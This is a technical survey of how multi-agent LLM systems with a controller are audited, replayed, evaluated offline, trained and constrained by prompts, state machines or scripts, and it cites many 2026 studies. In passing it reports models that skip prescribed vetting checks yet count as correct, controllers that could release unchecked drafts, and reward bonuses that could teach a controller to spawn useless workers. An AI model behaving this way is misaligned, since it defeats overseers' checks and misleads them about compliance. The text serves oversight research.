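Under free-form prompting, the harness can still record who received each message, so an auditor can tell whether the checker received one before the run ended. But the controller may have written "make sure the revenue figure holds up", which covers one claim, or "give this a quick read before it goes out", which might mean checking the facts or the style. It might also have asked the writer to check the draft. Someone has to read the messages and decide which ones count as requests for a check.

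Suppose 1,000 runs each contain twelve messages of 50 words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute takes 40 hours, and a new question may require reading them again. An auditor could instead read a random sample of 100 runs, but even if none of those contained a violation, about 3% of all runs still could.

A language model can read the messages faster, but if it classifies 98% of them correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all twelve right in only 78% of runs. Shah and Kathrotia cite an early test on logs of failed multi-agent runs, in which the best of three methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Another study they cite found structured queries more precise than text search for questions about delegation and blocked actions. Current models probably read logs much more accurately than those in the early test, but two readers can still disagree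 about what "a quick read" means.

### Finding the evidence in a large record

A complete log is of limited use if the auditor can't find anything in it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how much file organisation matters. Its system, QuantHarness, turns a request in ordinary language into a tested trading strategy. A model called the Judge reviews each strategy, and the harness then decides whether to freeze it as the final version.

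The records came from a test of that last step on 30 tasks. In 14 of them, Mao and colleagues added a comment to the strategy's code after the Judge had approved it. The comment did not change what the code did, but it changed the hash. The harness froze none of the 14 altered strategies when the identity check was on and all of them when it was off. These 28 records and the 16 from the unaltered tasks make up the 44 in the audit test.

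The auditor was a language model, GPT-5.5, which had to find 12 or 13 pieces of evidence for each record, such as the validation report and the approved code. An answer counted only if it gave the exact location and the matching hash. The auditor worked with three versions of every record:

| Files available to the auditor | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by stage, with links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
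| The same files, numbered and without links | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final outputs only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that saving the files is not enough. The result for the final outputs was partly inevitable, because the missing intermediate files still counted towards the total. The comparison between the first two rows is more interesting because the contents were identical, but it depends heavily on a limit of twelve lookups per record. In the organised version, a single lookup could return several pieces of evidence by their purpose, a function the unorganised version lacked. The auditor also needed more files for the replay, bringing the total to 21 or 22.

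The 43.2% therefore reflects the search tool and the limit as well as the organisation of the files. An auditor with a hundred lookups might have found everything in the unorganised version too. Mao and colleagues did not test this, though they say their comparison covers the organisation and the search tool together. The result is good evidence that an audit takes less work with an index, but weaker evidence that an audit without one would fail.

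A replay counted as successful only if the auditor found every file needed both to repeat the tests and to reconstruct the decision to freeze. With the unorganised files, it found everything needed to reconstruct the decision in six records, but it never found everything needed to repeat the tests. The replay repeated the validation and the backtest (a simulated run on past market data), but it used the Judge's saved proposal instead of running the Judge again. The 44 successful replays therefore show that the records were complete enough to repeat the mechanical steps, but they do not show whether the Judge would approve the same strategies again.

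### Long runs

In a long run, the transcript outgrows the model's context. The harness may then replace older parts with a summary, save notes for later, or return to an earlier state after an error. Shah and Kathrotia's audit architecture, published in November 2026, records each such movement of information. It covers eight kinds, including tool results entering the context, the controller's own actions, and the handover of a task to another agent.

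A trace of calls may not show what goes wrong in these steps. Suppose the user of the briefing system asks for audited figures only, and the harness drops this condition when it summarises the transcript. The controller then accepts a draft with an unaudited half-year figure. Every call is valid, and the checker has found a source for each claim. Only the context before the call shows that the condition is missing. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

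They find that current tracing formats generally cover times, roles and call identifiers but lack these fields:

- labels for how far to trust each piece of content and how sensitive it is;
- a comparison of the user's constraints before and after each summary;
- the sources of memories that the harness has merged;
- the number of times the system has used an approval;
- a link between restored files and the state of the model server.

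The last field concerns intermediate results that a server stores to save computation. If the harness undoes a step but the server keeps that step's results, the step can still influence the model. In another cited study, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. They used six types of fault, such as a dropped constraint or the reuse of an old approval, with 20 runs for each type.

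| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New records, checks by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Most of the gap was predictable, because the new records were designed to expose these kinds of faults and the older formats lacked the fields needed to show them. The 16.7% for tool calls is 20 runs, the same number that one type of fault contributed. A different mix of faults would give different percentages. The test used controlled runs, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice.

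Removing individual fields is a better test of their value. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between pieces of content, to 65.0% without the approval and server fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of constraints. The records are small and quick to write, averaging 524 bytes with a median delay of between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of record. The model-based checks and the storage of full texts add further overhead.

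### Replay from recorded responses

Khatchadourian's controlled replay lets the model choose again, whereas a recorded replay, like Sureshkumar's, also takes the model's responses from the log. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a tool that places a proxy between an agent and the network. The proxy records every exchange and later plays back the responses with the network switched off. All 250 replays across five workloads reproduced the recorded run, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

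Such agreement is built into the method, but it requires a thorough record. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the requirements for such a replay: the code and settings must be unchanged, the system's own steps must be deterministic, and the record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. The replay must also check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the stored response.

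*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that can use replay to find violations of these conditions. In strict mode, the system reruns the code with the stored responses and stops at the first event that differs from the log. If a step reads the current time directly, the original run works normally but the strict replay fails at that step.

For a restricted controller, this kind of replay can test whether the harness enforced the restrictions. *PACE* reruns the permission checks on the stored proposals, and the replay succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. An auditor of the briefing system could likewise check each of the controller's recorded calls against the version of the stage table named in its log entry. If the log shows that the harness allowed `accept` when the table forbids it, the auditor has found a fault without running any model. The method also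 works for free-form instructions, but the code can recheck much less.

An auditor can learn little from the word "replay" alone. *NovaFabric* (2026) offers five replay modes, three of which do not rerun anything. One of those three, called "exact", only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact replay. Even a successful replay shows only that the run is consistent with its record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that a successful replay does not show whether the outside world is still the same. In the briefing example, the company may have corrected its press release since the run.

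### Tracing a claim to its source

A hash chain connects each entry to the one before it in time, even when the two have nothing to do with each other. To find out where the 14% came from, an auditor needs links from each result to the material behind it. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, call this execution lineage. They represent the work as a graph of steps and give each step $v$ an identity:

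$$k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u : u \in \text{pred}(v)\})$$

Here $h$ is a hash function, $\sigma_v$ is the specification of the step, $x_v$ is the hash of its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identities of the steps that this step directly depends on. If the source for claim 4 changes, the identities of the draft and the check that depend on it also change. The research on claim 1 keeps its identity, so the system can reuse it. An auditor can follow the same links backwards from a sentence in the briefing to the press release.

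Rosen and Rosen compared this design with two ordinary agent loops on a memo about expanding a telehealth service, with three runs per condition. In the first task, new material arrived about recruiting staff, which had no bearing on the memo. The lineage system left the memo untouched in all three runs. Both loops rewrote it every time, and one added recruiting material in two runs and the other in all three. In the second task, a changed criterion did affect the memo. All the systems updated the memo correctly, but only the lineage system kept the intermediate documents fully consistent with the new criterion. It took 73.6 seconds, compared with 38.7 and 31.1 for the loops.

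The lineage system had a decisive advantage in the first task because it received the dependency graph, which already showed that the memo was unaffected. The loops received a request to update the memo and had to infer this. The experiment therefore shows what correct links make possible, but not how well a developer or a model can draw them for a new task. The links also record only what a step received, not what it used. A writer with two sources may have used only one, or taken the figure from neither.

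### Reasons and workers' steps

An auditor can't tell from even a complete log of calls why the controller made them. If the controller calls the writer to revise claim 4 instead of requesting a better source, it may have judged the claim unimportant, or the sampling may have produced an unlikely choice. Logging the probabilities can help distinguish these cases, but it doesn't explain the probabilities themselves. Developers could require a written reason with every call, but auditors would then have free text to read again, and the stated reason might not be the real one.

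Free-form instructions are more useful to an auditor in this case. When the controller writes that the half-year number is good enough, the auditor can see directly that it lowered the standard of evidence. A call to `ask_writer` could have the same outcome without leaving any sign of this in the log.

An auditor with the saved context and access to the same model can test a suspected cause of a choice. For example, they can remove the checker's report from the context, sample the next call a hundred times, and compare the choices with a hundred samples from the full context. A clear difference would show that the report influenced the choice, though not that it was decisive in the original run.

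The controller's trace also contains little of what happens inside a worker. If the researcher replies that no better source exists, the auditor can't tell whether it looked for one. The worker's harness has to keep its own trace, with an identifier that links it to the controller's call. If the worker is another company's service, the auditor may have only the reply.

### Record-keeping under the AI Act

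Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

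As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both duties.

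Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record for other systems. The Act does not mention rejected calls, allowed actions or hash chains. Technical standards may eventually specify the details, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared.

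*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. In the briefing system, an entry for `ask_human` would show that a person answered, but not whether they had opened the draft.

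## Evaluating and training a controller from its logged choices

Developers can use the log that an auditor reads to estimate how a different controller would have performed, or to train one.

### Logged choices as examples

When the action set is finite, each logged choice is a labelled example that pairs a state with the action the controller took there, and the outcome is known when the run ends. If 1,000 briefing runs have passed through the stage Failed, a developer can count how many continued with the researcher and how many with the writer, and compare the outcomes of the two groups.

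Such a comparison can mislead because the log records only the outcome of the action the controller took, and the controller may have had reasons for taking it. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that a request's difficulty can influence both the system's choice and the result. For example, if the controller sends mainly the most doubtful claims to the researcher, runs that use the researcher may have worse results even though the researcher helps.

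Free-form instructions are harder to use for evaluation or training because the controller rarely writes the same message twice. A thousand runs may contain a thousand different messages to the researcher, each with one outcome. Developers could sort the messages into kinds, but like an auditor, they would have to decide what the controller was asking for in each one.

### Reweighting old runs

A method called inverse propensity scoring corrects for the old controller's preferences. It counts each logged run more heavily the likelier the new policy would have been to make the same choices. For $n$ runs with rewards $R_i$, the estimated value of the new policy is

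$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

Suppose two policies differ in one choice. With an unchecked draft, the old policy calls the checker with probability 0.2 and the writer with probability 0.8, and the new policy does the reverse. The log might look like this:

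| Call | Runs | Good briefings | Weight | Weighted good briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_checker` | 200 | 180 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 720 |
| `ask_writer` | 800 | 480 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 120 |

The old policy produced a good briefing in 66% of runs, and we estimate that the new one would do so in 84%. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) proves that such estimates are right on average over many logs (unbiased), without any model of how rewards arise.

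The formula contains no probabilities for the workers' replies because these appear in the probability of a trace under both policies and cancel if the workers stay the same. This is a large practical advantage of separating the controller's choices from the workers' text.

The weights become unstable in longer runs. If the controller faces the same choice five times and calls the checker each time, the weight is $4^5 = 1{,}024$. The old policy does this in only one of 3,125 runs, while the new one would do it in 33%. A log of 1,000 runs will probably contain no such run, and the estimate then leaves out a third of what the new policy would do. If the log contains one, that run counts as much as 1,024 runs with a weight of 1. By a standard approximation, an estimate from the 1,000 logged runs is only about as precise as one from three runs of the new policy.

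Developers can cap the weights or divide by their sum instead of by $n$. Both changes reduce the estimate's variance but add some bias. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) adds a model that predicts each action's reward and uses the weights to correct the model's errors. The resulting estimate is unbiased if either the model or the old probabilities are accurate.

For text, the weight is a product over tokens, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) computes from the models' log-probabilities. If the new controller gives every token of a 50-token instruction a probability 10% higher than the logged controller did, the weight is 117. More often, the log contains hardly any relevant examples, because a language model gives almost no probability to most of what another policy would write, as Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap*.

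Replacing one choice in a stored run and keeping the rest assumes that the later actions would have stayed the same. Gonuguntla tested this assumption on programming agents by copying runs partway through and continuing them with a different model. On average, 61% to 94% of the later actions differed from the original, compared with 16% to 67% when the same model continued. Predictions made by combining parts of stored runs were wrong in all five cases where the prediction or the real result was a success. Those five cases are weak evidence because the two small models solved at most 3% of the tasks, but the change in later actions appeared across about 700 copies. Reweighting avoids the problem because it leaves each run intact and changes only how much the whole run counts.

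### What the log needs for this

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), each log entry must contain the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the old policy took that action. The audit entry in the previous section lacked the probability. The logged probability must be the one with which the harness actually produces the action. In the earlier example with two allowed actions, masking raised the probability of `ask_human` from 0.03 to 0.6, so logging 0.03 would make the action's weight 20 times too large.

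Reasoning in text before each call makes this harder. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the exact probability of an action is then a sum over every reasoning text that could lead to it, which nobody can compute. Developers can approximate it by sampling the controller many times in the same state, but each sample takes more compute.

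The old policy must also have given some probability to every action the new one might take. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls this condition support and suggests guaranteeing every action a minimum probability. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that without support, more data from the old policy does not help, because the missing action never appears.

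A controller at temperature zero violates this condition in every state. Temperature zero does the most to make runs repeatable, but it makes the log nearly useless for judging alternatives. Developers can largely avoid this conflict by having ordinary code draw the action from the controller's probabilities with a recorded seed. Replaying the draw from the stored probabilities then gives the same choice. If each allowed action has a probability of at least 5%, the weight of a single choice cannot exceed 20. Random draws will give some live runs a worse choice, but the stage table still applies, so a random choice cannot release an unchecked draft.

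*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the policy that collects the data greatly affects the accuracy of later estimates, so these random choices are worth planning before deployment.

Developers who did not record the probabilities have to estimate them. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach that seven students used. They described each turn by one of four tool choices and one of two styles, and trained classifiers to estimate how likely the deployed system had been to make each choice. The estimates for tools were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability is 0.2, an error of 15 points can lower the estimate to 0.05, and a weight that should be 4 becomes 16.

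Ozolcer and Bae's main result was that always using a tool had the highest overall value, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the score weights its parts. Never using a tool did better on the unweighted objective score and on user satisfaction. They also found that constant tool use harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence, but the study had seven users in four groups, so this finding may be based on one or two people.

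*Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with advertising systems that also lack recorded probabilities. It estimates outcomes with a reward model and recommends live testing for any new policy that often takes actions the log barely covers. The same rule would suit controllers.

### Learning from runs that passed a check

*Training the Orchestrator*, from June 2026, turns logged choices into training data for a controller in a planning system. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for objects, actions and goals. A conventional program searches for a plan, and a validator checks whether the plan reaches the goal. If something fails, the controller picks an agent to repair it and both programs run again, for at most ten rounds.

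The action set has 21 agents. Thirteen come from an earlier system, most of them language models that each fix one kind of error, such as invented predicates. Five are ordinary programs that, for example, reorder the steps of a plan. The last three are language models that repair faults in the formal description, such as missing facts about the starting position. Each agent's number is a single token, so the controller outputs only one token and the distortion from masking cannot arise.

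*Training the Orchestrator* collected training data by running GPT-5-mini as the controller on problems from 11 domains, keeping a run only if the validator accepted its final plan. It expanded about 200 such runs to 5,000 by rewording the tasks and renaming objects. A language model then judged the individual steps, which cut the set to 2,000 runs containing 12,000 to 15,000 choices. The paper used these to train Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, to predict the chosen agent $a^*$ in each state $s$ by minimising $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$.

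Three choices never reach the trained model. Code calls a recovery agent if there is no formal description yet, calls the syntax agent after a syntax error, and stops when the validator accepts a plan. These rules settle about 35% of all choices. The table compares the complete system with two prompted controllers that had the same 21 agents:

| Tasks | Controller | Success | Model calls per task | Reported cost per task |
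|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 4.8 | $0.18 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | 97.8% | 3.7 | $0.06 |
| | Trained, with rules | 94.9% | 2.2 | $0.004 |
| Natural Plan | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 6.8 | $0.22 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | 91.7% | 5.4 | $0.08 |
| | Trained, with rules | 88.8% | 3.2 | $0.004 |
| Classical planning | GPT-5-mini | 93.0% | 4.8 | $0.18 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash (some tasks only) | 93.0% | 4.3 | $0.06 |
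| | Trained, with rules | 95.8% | 2.6 | $0.004 |

The trained controller did better than its teacher on all three sets of tasks. *Training the Orchestrator* attributes this to the three rules and to the filter, which removed the teacher's failures. It calls the filter essential but reports no results with either the filter or the rules removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The headline saving, a factor of 45 over GPT-5-mini, is calculated from a cost for the prompted systems that includes the worker agents' tokens and a cost for the trained system that covers only the small controller on a local chip. Most of the trained system's workers are still language models, which also cost money to run. The drop in model calls by about half is a better guide to what the whole system saves.

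Success here also means only that the plan solves the formal problem. If the translation dropped one of the user's conditions, the validator could accept a plan that violates it.

The controller transferred fairly well to new kinds of problems. When four of the 11 domains were left out of training, its success rate on them stayed within about five points of the usual rate for PlanBench-style tasks and within about eight points for classical ones.

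### Learning from the team's result

An earlier system, Puppeteer, learned without a teacher. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained a central policy that picks the next worker, while the workers themselves stayed unchanged. Each worker combines a model, a way of reasoning (such as criticising or summarising) and a set of tools. At the end of a run the policy receives a reward for the quality of the answer, minus a cost that grows with the number of steps. The training method, REINFORCE, then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

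$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In words, a high reward $R$ makes every choice in the run more likely in future.

During training, the average score rose from 0.689 to 0.773 with a pool of larger models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, but only from 0.627 to 0.632 with a pool of smaller ones, where scores fell on two of the four tasks. Token use declined in almost all settings. The policy learned to stop earlier with the larger models. With the smaller ones, it used about as many workers as before but chose workers that used fewer tokens.

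Later systems extended this approach. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that ParaManager put workers and tools into one action set, and that WideSeek-R1 trained the controller and its workers together. The AI company Moonshot reported training the controller of Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 workers across 1,500 steps. The controller's reward included bonuses for working in parallel and for workers that finished. Moonshot reduced these bonuses to zero during training. Permanent bonuses could have taught the controller to start workers that contribute nothing.

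The survey found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. But Puppeteer's action set includes an agent that ends the run, and its cost term rewards calling that agent sooner. Liu and Xiong's controller, from November 2026, also has a `stop` action and is penalized for every call it makes before stopping.

### Which choice earned the result

REINFORCE gives all choices in a run the same credit. If a briefing succeeds after four useful calls and one pointless one, training makes all five more likely. The pointless call also appears in failed runs, so the error eventually averages out, but this takes many runs, and more when each run is longer. Working out which choices deserve credit is called credit assignment.

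The survey argues that this is especially hard for a controller. If the controller adds a worker and the run succeeds, the log cannot show whether the run would have succeeded without that worker. That outcome has to be estimated, because the run without the worker never took place.

Liu and Xiong address a related difficulty, which is that the value of one choice can depend on another. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of new to old probability for the choice at step $t$. For two choices, the change in a run's weight splits exactly into three parts:

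$$\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1 - 1) + (\rho_2 - 1) + (\rho_1 - 1)(\rho_2 - 1)$$

If both ratios are 4, this is 15 = 3 + 3 + 9. Common training objectives use only the parts for single choices, so they would miss the 9. If both ratios are 1.1, the pair contributes only 0.01 of 0.21, so omitting it does little harm when the policy changes slightly. Liu and Xiong's method also estimates the effect of every pair.

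In the programming tasks, one worker tests and repairs a program, so it is useful only after another worker has written one. The full method used this worker in all four training runs. A version without the pairs never proposed it and called a second programmer instead. Adding the pairs raised accuracy by 17.3 points on the programming benchmark MBPP and by 7.2 on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The gains were only 1.4 and 0.6 points on two other benchmarks, and there was no gain on a third. Pairs therefore seem to matter most when one worker needs another's output.

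This comparison is more reliable than the one with 15 published systems. In the latter, a single run of the trained controller reached 81.1% on MBPP with 5,100 tokens, while the most accurate published system reached 71.8% with 48,500. But only Liu and Xiong's workers had a search tool for finding the problem in the long test documents. Training for MBPP also used about 170 million tokens, about as many as 33,000 runs of the trained controller would use.

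Their method limits the instability of the weights by restricting how far one update can move the policy. If no probability changes by more than 25%, the weight of five choices cannot exceed $1.25^5 \approx 3.1$, far below the 1,024 in the earlier example. The method also tries a few larger changes. It accepts a new policy, whatever the size of the change, only if fresh runs of the old one show with 95% confidence that the new one is better. The data came from a policy that initially chose uniformly at random, so every available action had support. This works well in a laboratory, but few companies would run a live service that way.

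### Lucky choices and new workers

*Training the Orchestrator* describes the choices in accepted runs as demonstrably correct, but acceptance shows only that the run as a whole worked. Suppose that in some state, calling the researcher leads to success 60% of the time and calling the writer 40%, but the teacher calls the writer in 80 of 100 runs and the researcher in the other 20. Then 32 runs succeed with the writer and 12 with the researcher. Because the writer appears in 73% of the successful runs, a model that imitates them and always takes its most likely action will call the writer every time it reaches that state.

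Dividing each success by the probability of the choice corrects this, since 12 / 0.2 = 60 and 32 / 0.8 = 40. The learning rule in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* uses the same division. The filter in *Training the Orchestrator* does not, so it may preserve the teacher's habits along with its good decisions. The 25 or so variants made from each accepted run also repeat any lucky choices in it. The judge model may have removed some of them, but it rated steps on how coherent they looked, not on whether they helped. *Training the Orchestrator* acknowledges that imitation cannot produce strategies the teacher never showed.

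Changing the workers raises a separate problem, because even a correctly trained policy has learned the strengths of particular workers. Puppeteer learned to stop early with strong models but not with weak ones. If a company trained it on the strong pool and later switched to cheaper models, the controller might stop before they had finished. Dang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each pool and did not test such a switch. *Training the Orchestrator* tested its controller on held-out domains, but with the same 21 agents. The survey also lists transfer to teams of a different size as an open problem, and notes that a controller can learn to send nearly everything to one slightly better worker. Such a controller would collect little evidence about the others.

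Old logs also become much less useful when a worker changes. The workers' probabilities cancel in the weights only if the workers haven't changed, so replacing the researcher invalidates the weight of every run that called the old one. If the log records worker versions, developers can still use the runs in which the controller never called the researcher, but they need new runs to learn when calling the new one is worthwhile.

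## The same procedure as a prompt, as a state machine and as code

Developers who want a system to follow a procedure can write it in the controller's prompt, build it into the stage table, or turn it into a program that needs no controller.

### Three versions of the briefing procedure

As a prompt-steered script, the briefing procedure could read:

```text
Research the company, then have the writer draft the briefing and the
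checker compare every claim with its source. If a claim fails, find a
better source or have the writer revise it, and check the draft again.
Never release an unchecked draft. After three failed checks, ask a person.
```

The state machine is the stage table from earlier, with a counter for failed checks. The fixed script could look like this:

```python
def briefing(company):
    material = researcher(company)
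    draft = writer(material)
    for attempt in range(3):
        verdict, failed_claims = checker(draft)
        if verdict == "pass":
            return draft
        for claim in failed_claims:
            material += researcher(company, claim)
        draft = writer(material, draft)
    return ask_human(draft)
```

Suppose the checker fails claims 2, 4 and 7 and adds a comment that their sources are about a different company with the same name. None of the three versions provides for this.

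| Version | Who decides the next step | What happens after the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The controller | It can tell the researcher which company is meant and start again, or delete the three claims and release the rest unchecked |
| State machine | The controller, among the calls the harness allows | It can read the comment but has no call for "wrong company", so its best choice is `ask_human` |
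| Fixed script | The code | It ignores the comment, requests new sources for the three claims, and gives the draft to a person after three failed checks |

The prompt allows both the best and the worst response. The script may waste several worker calls on the wrong company, but like the state machine, it can't release a draft that has not passed a check.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

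A fair comparison of these versions uses the same model, sampling settings, workers, tools, error messages and retry limit for each. Each version also needs the same rules, stated in the same detail, and the same amount of debugging. The measure must suit all versions too. If it only checks whether the steps ran in order, the script wins by definition. Dhage's experiment also showed how a change in what the harness records can look like a change in behaviour.

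The wording of the rules can matter more than how they are enforced. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 a set of business procedures in its prompt. The model completed 60.8% of tasks correctly with the original text and 82.6% with a version that named the exact tool for each step and spelled out thresholds and special cases. It completed 78.0% when a server released the more precise version one step at a time. A researcher who compared only the original prompt with the step-by-step server would have attributed the 17-point gain to enforcement, although it came from better instructions.

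### Prompts against state machines

In an early comparison, *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models answer 1,034 questions by querying a database. Its state machine starts by listing the tables, then moves through states for inspecting them, writing a query and verifying the result, with a separate state for errors. The model can write any command. Code chooses the next state, mostly based on the type of command and whether it worked, though the design also allows a model to choose it.

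One of the baselines was a prompt whose worked examples followed the same order of steps:

| Version | GPT-3.5: solved | GPT-3.5: cost | GPT-4: solved | GPT-4: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| Prompt with the same order of steps | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| State machine | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

The state machine solved more tasks than the matching prompt at about a fifth to a quarter of the cost. However, the prompt repeated about 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples at every step, while the longest instruction for a single state had 400. The gain could therefore come from shorter, better-timed instructions as well as from control over the order of steps. Several later systems also encode procedures as graphs or state machines. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites a benchmark, FlowBench, in which even strong models struggled to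 follow supplied workflows reliably.

Schabert and Peters's main experiment is much larger, with 15,475 runs on procedures from 13 business areas. Four models received the precise version either in the system prompt or from a server that released the next step only after the model reported on the current one. Unlike Ahn and Kim's test of prompt rules, this experiment measures whether a model carries out the steps.

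| Model | Followed the procedure: prompt | Followed the procedure: step by step | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 |

When the procedure for vetting business customers was in the prompt, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. With the server, this share fell to between 0% and 8%. An ordinary accuracy score counts these answers as successes, but a bank that has to prove it vetted a customer could not use them.

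The gain in compliance is less certain than it appears in the table, because a run counted as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, the compliance rate under the server fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They also debugged the procedures using records from the step-by-step condition, on the same tasks they later used for the results, but did no equivalent debugging for the prompt.

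Performance varied greatly with the type of procedure. Averaged across the models, the share of runs that were both correct and compliant rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where models had followed the prompt poorly, and fell by 21.6 points in video classification, whose steps branch. A model that sees only the current step can't use a later one to interpret it. In a pilot run on customer complaints, the instructions put the check for whether to escalate a case before the check for whether it was already resolved, and the models followed that order. Reversing the two checks reduced the server's disadvantage from 14 points to 4.

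### How strongly to enforce the state

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares four options between a rule in the prompt and a refusal by the harness, using simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 turns, a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again without wanting it repeated. A project succeeds only if the agent carries out every step at the right time and never repeats one unless told to.

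The agent always had the rules and the conversation. In three conditions it also received an accurate checklist, an instruction for the current turn (such as "already done"), or that instruction plus a gate that refused forbidden steps. The table gives the share of successful projects with ten steps:

| Support | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
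| Checklist | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Instruction for the turn | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A model shown the correct state did not always act on it. In one run, the larger model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. The same model did better with a status list it kept itself (0.70), even though nothing verified that list.

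The evidence that the gate works better than the instruction is weaker. The main scoring counted a booking code as a new booking even when the agent quoted it while declining to act. Under a more lenient scoring, the difference was no longer significant for the larger model.

Reasoning reduced the need for enforcement. A still stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, completed all 32 projects without enforcement when one sentence in the brief stated that each step happens only once. Without that sentence, it completed 16.

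A gate can also make results worse if it has the wrong state. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the gate's records about twice per project, and the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.41. A more realistic problem is that the gate can misidentify which step a user means. When another model reworded the users' requests, the software still identified the right step about 97.6% of the time. But the success rate with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78, because a single misread request can spoil a 44-turn project. The versions without a gate or instructions did not get significantly worse.

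In a further test, the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due. A gate that enforced the software's judgement blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The smaller model scored 0.55 with this gate and 0.63 with the conversation alone. This suggests that the briefing system should enforce conditions that code can verify from the record, such as whether the current draft has passed a check. Deciding whether the research is thorough enough requires a model to judge text, and a gate based on that judgement would enforce the model's errors too.

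### A fixed script against a model in charge

The studies above used a model at every step. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared that approach with a script that sets the entire order of steps. The task was to translate 382 programs into Python from COBOL, an old language still common in banks and government. The programs came from a public test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines.

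Both conditions ran in the same system, called ATLAS, with the same models, prompts and six tools. The tools could read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run shell commands and manage versions of the code. Under the script, code applied the model's edits, validated them and ran the tests in a fixed order, with a limited number of retries. In the other condition, the model chose the tools, their order, the retries and when to stop.

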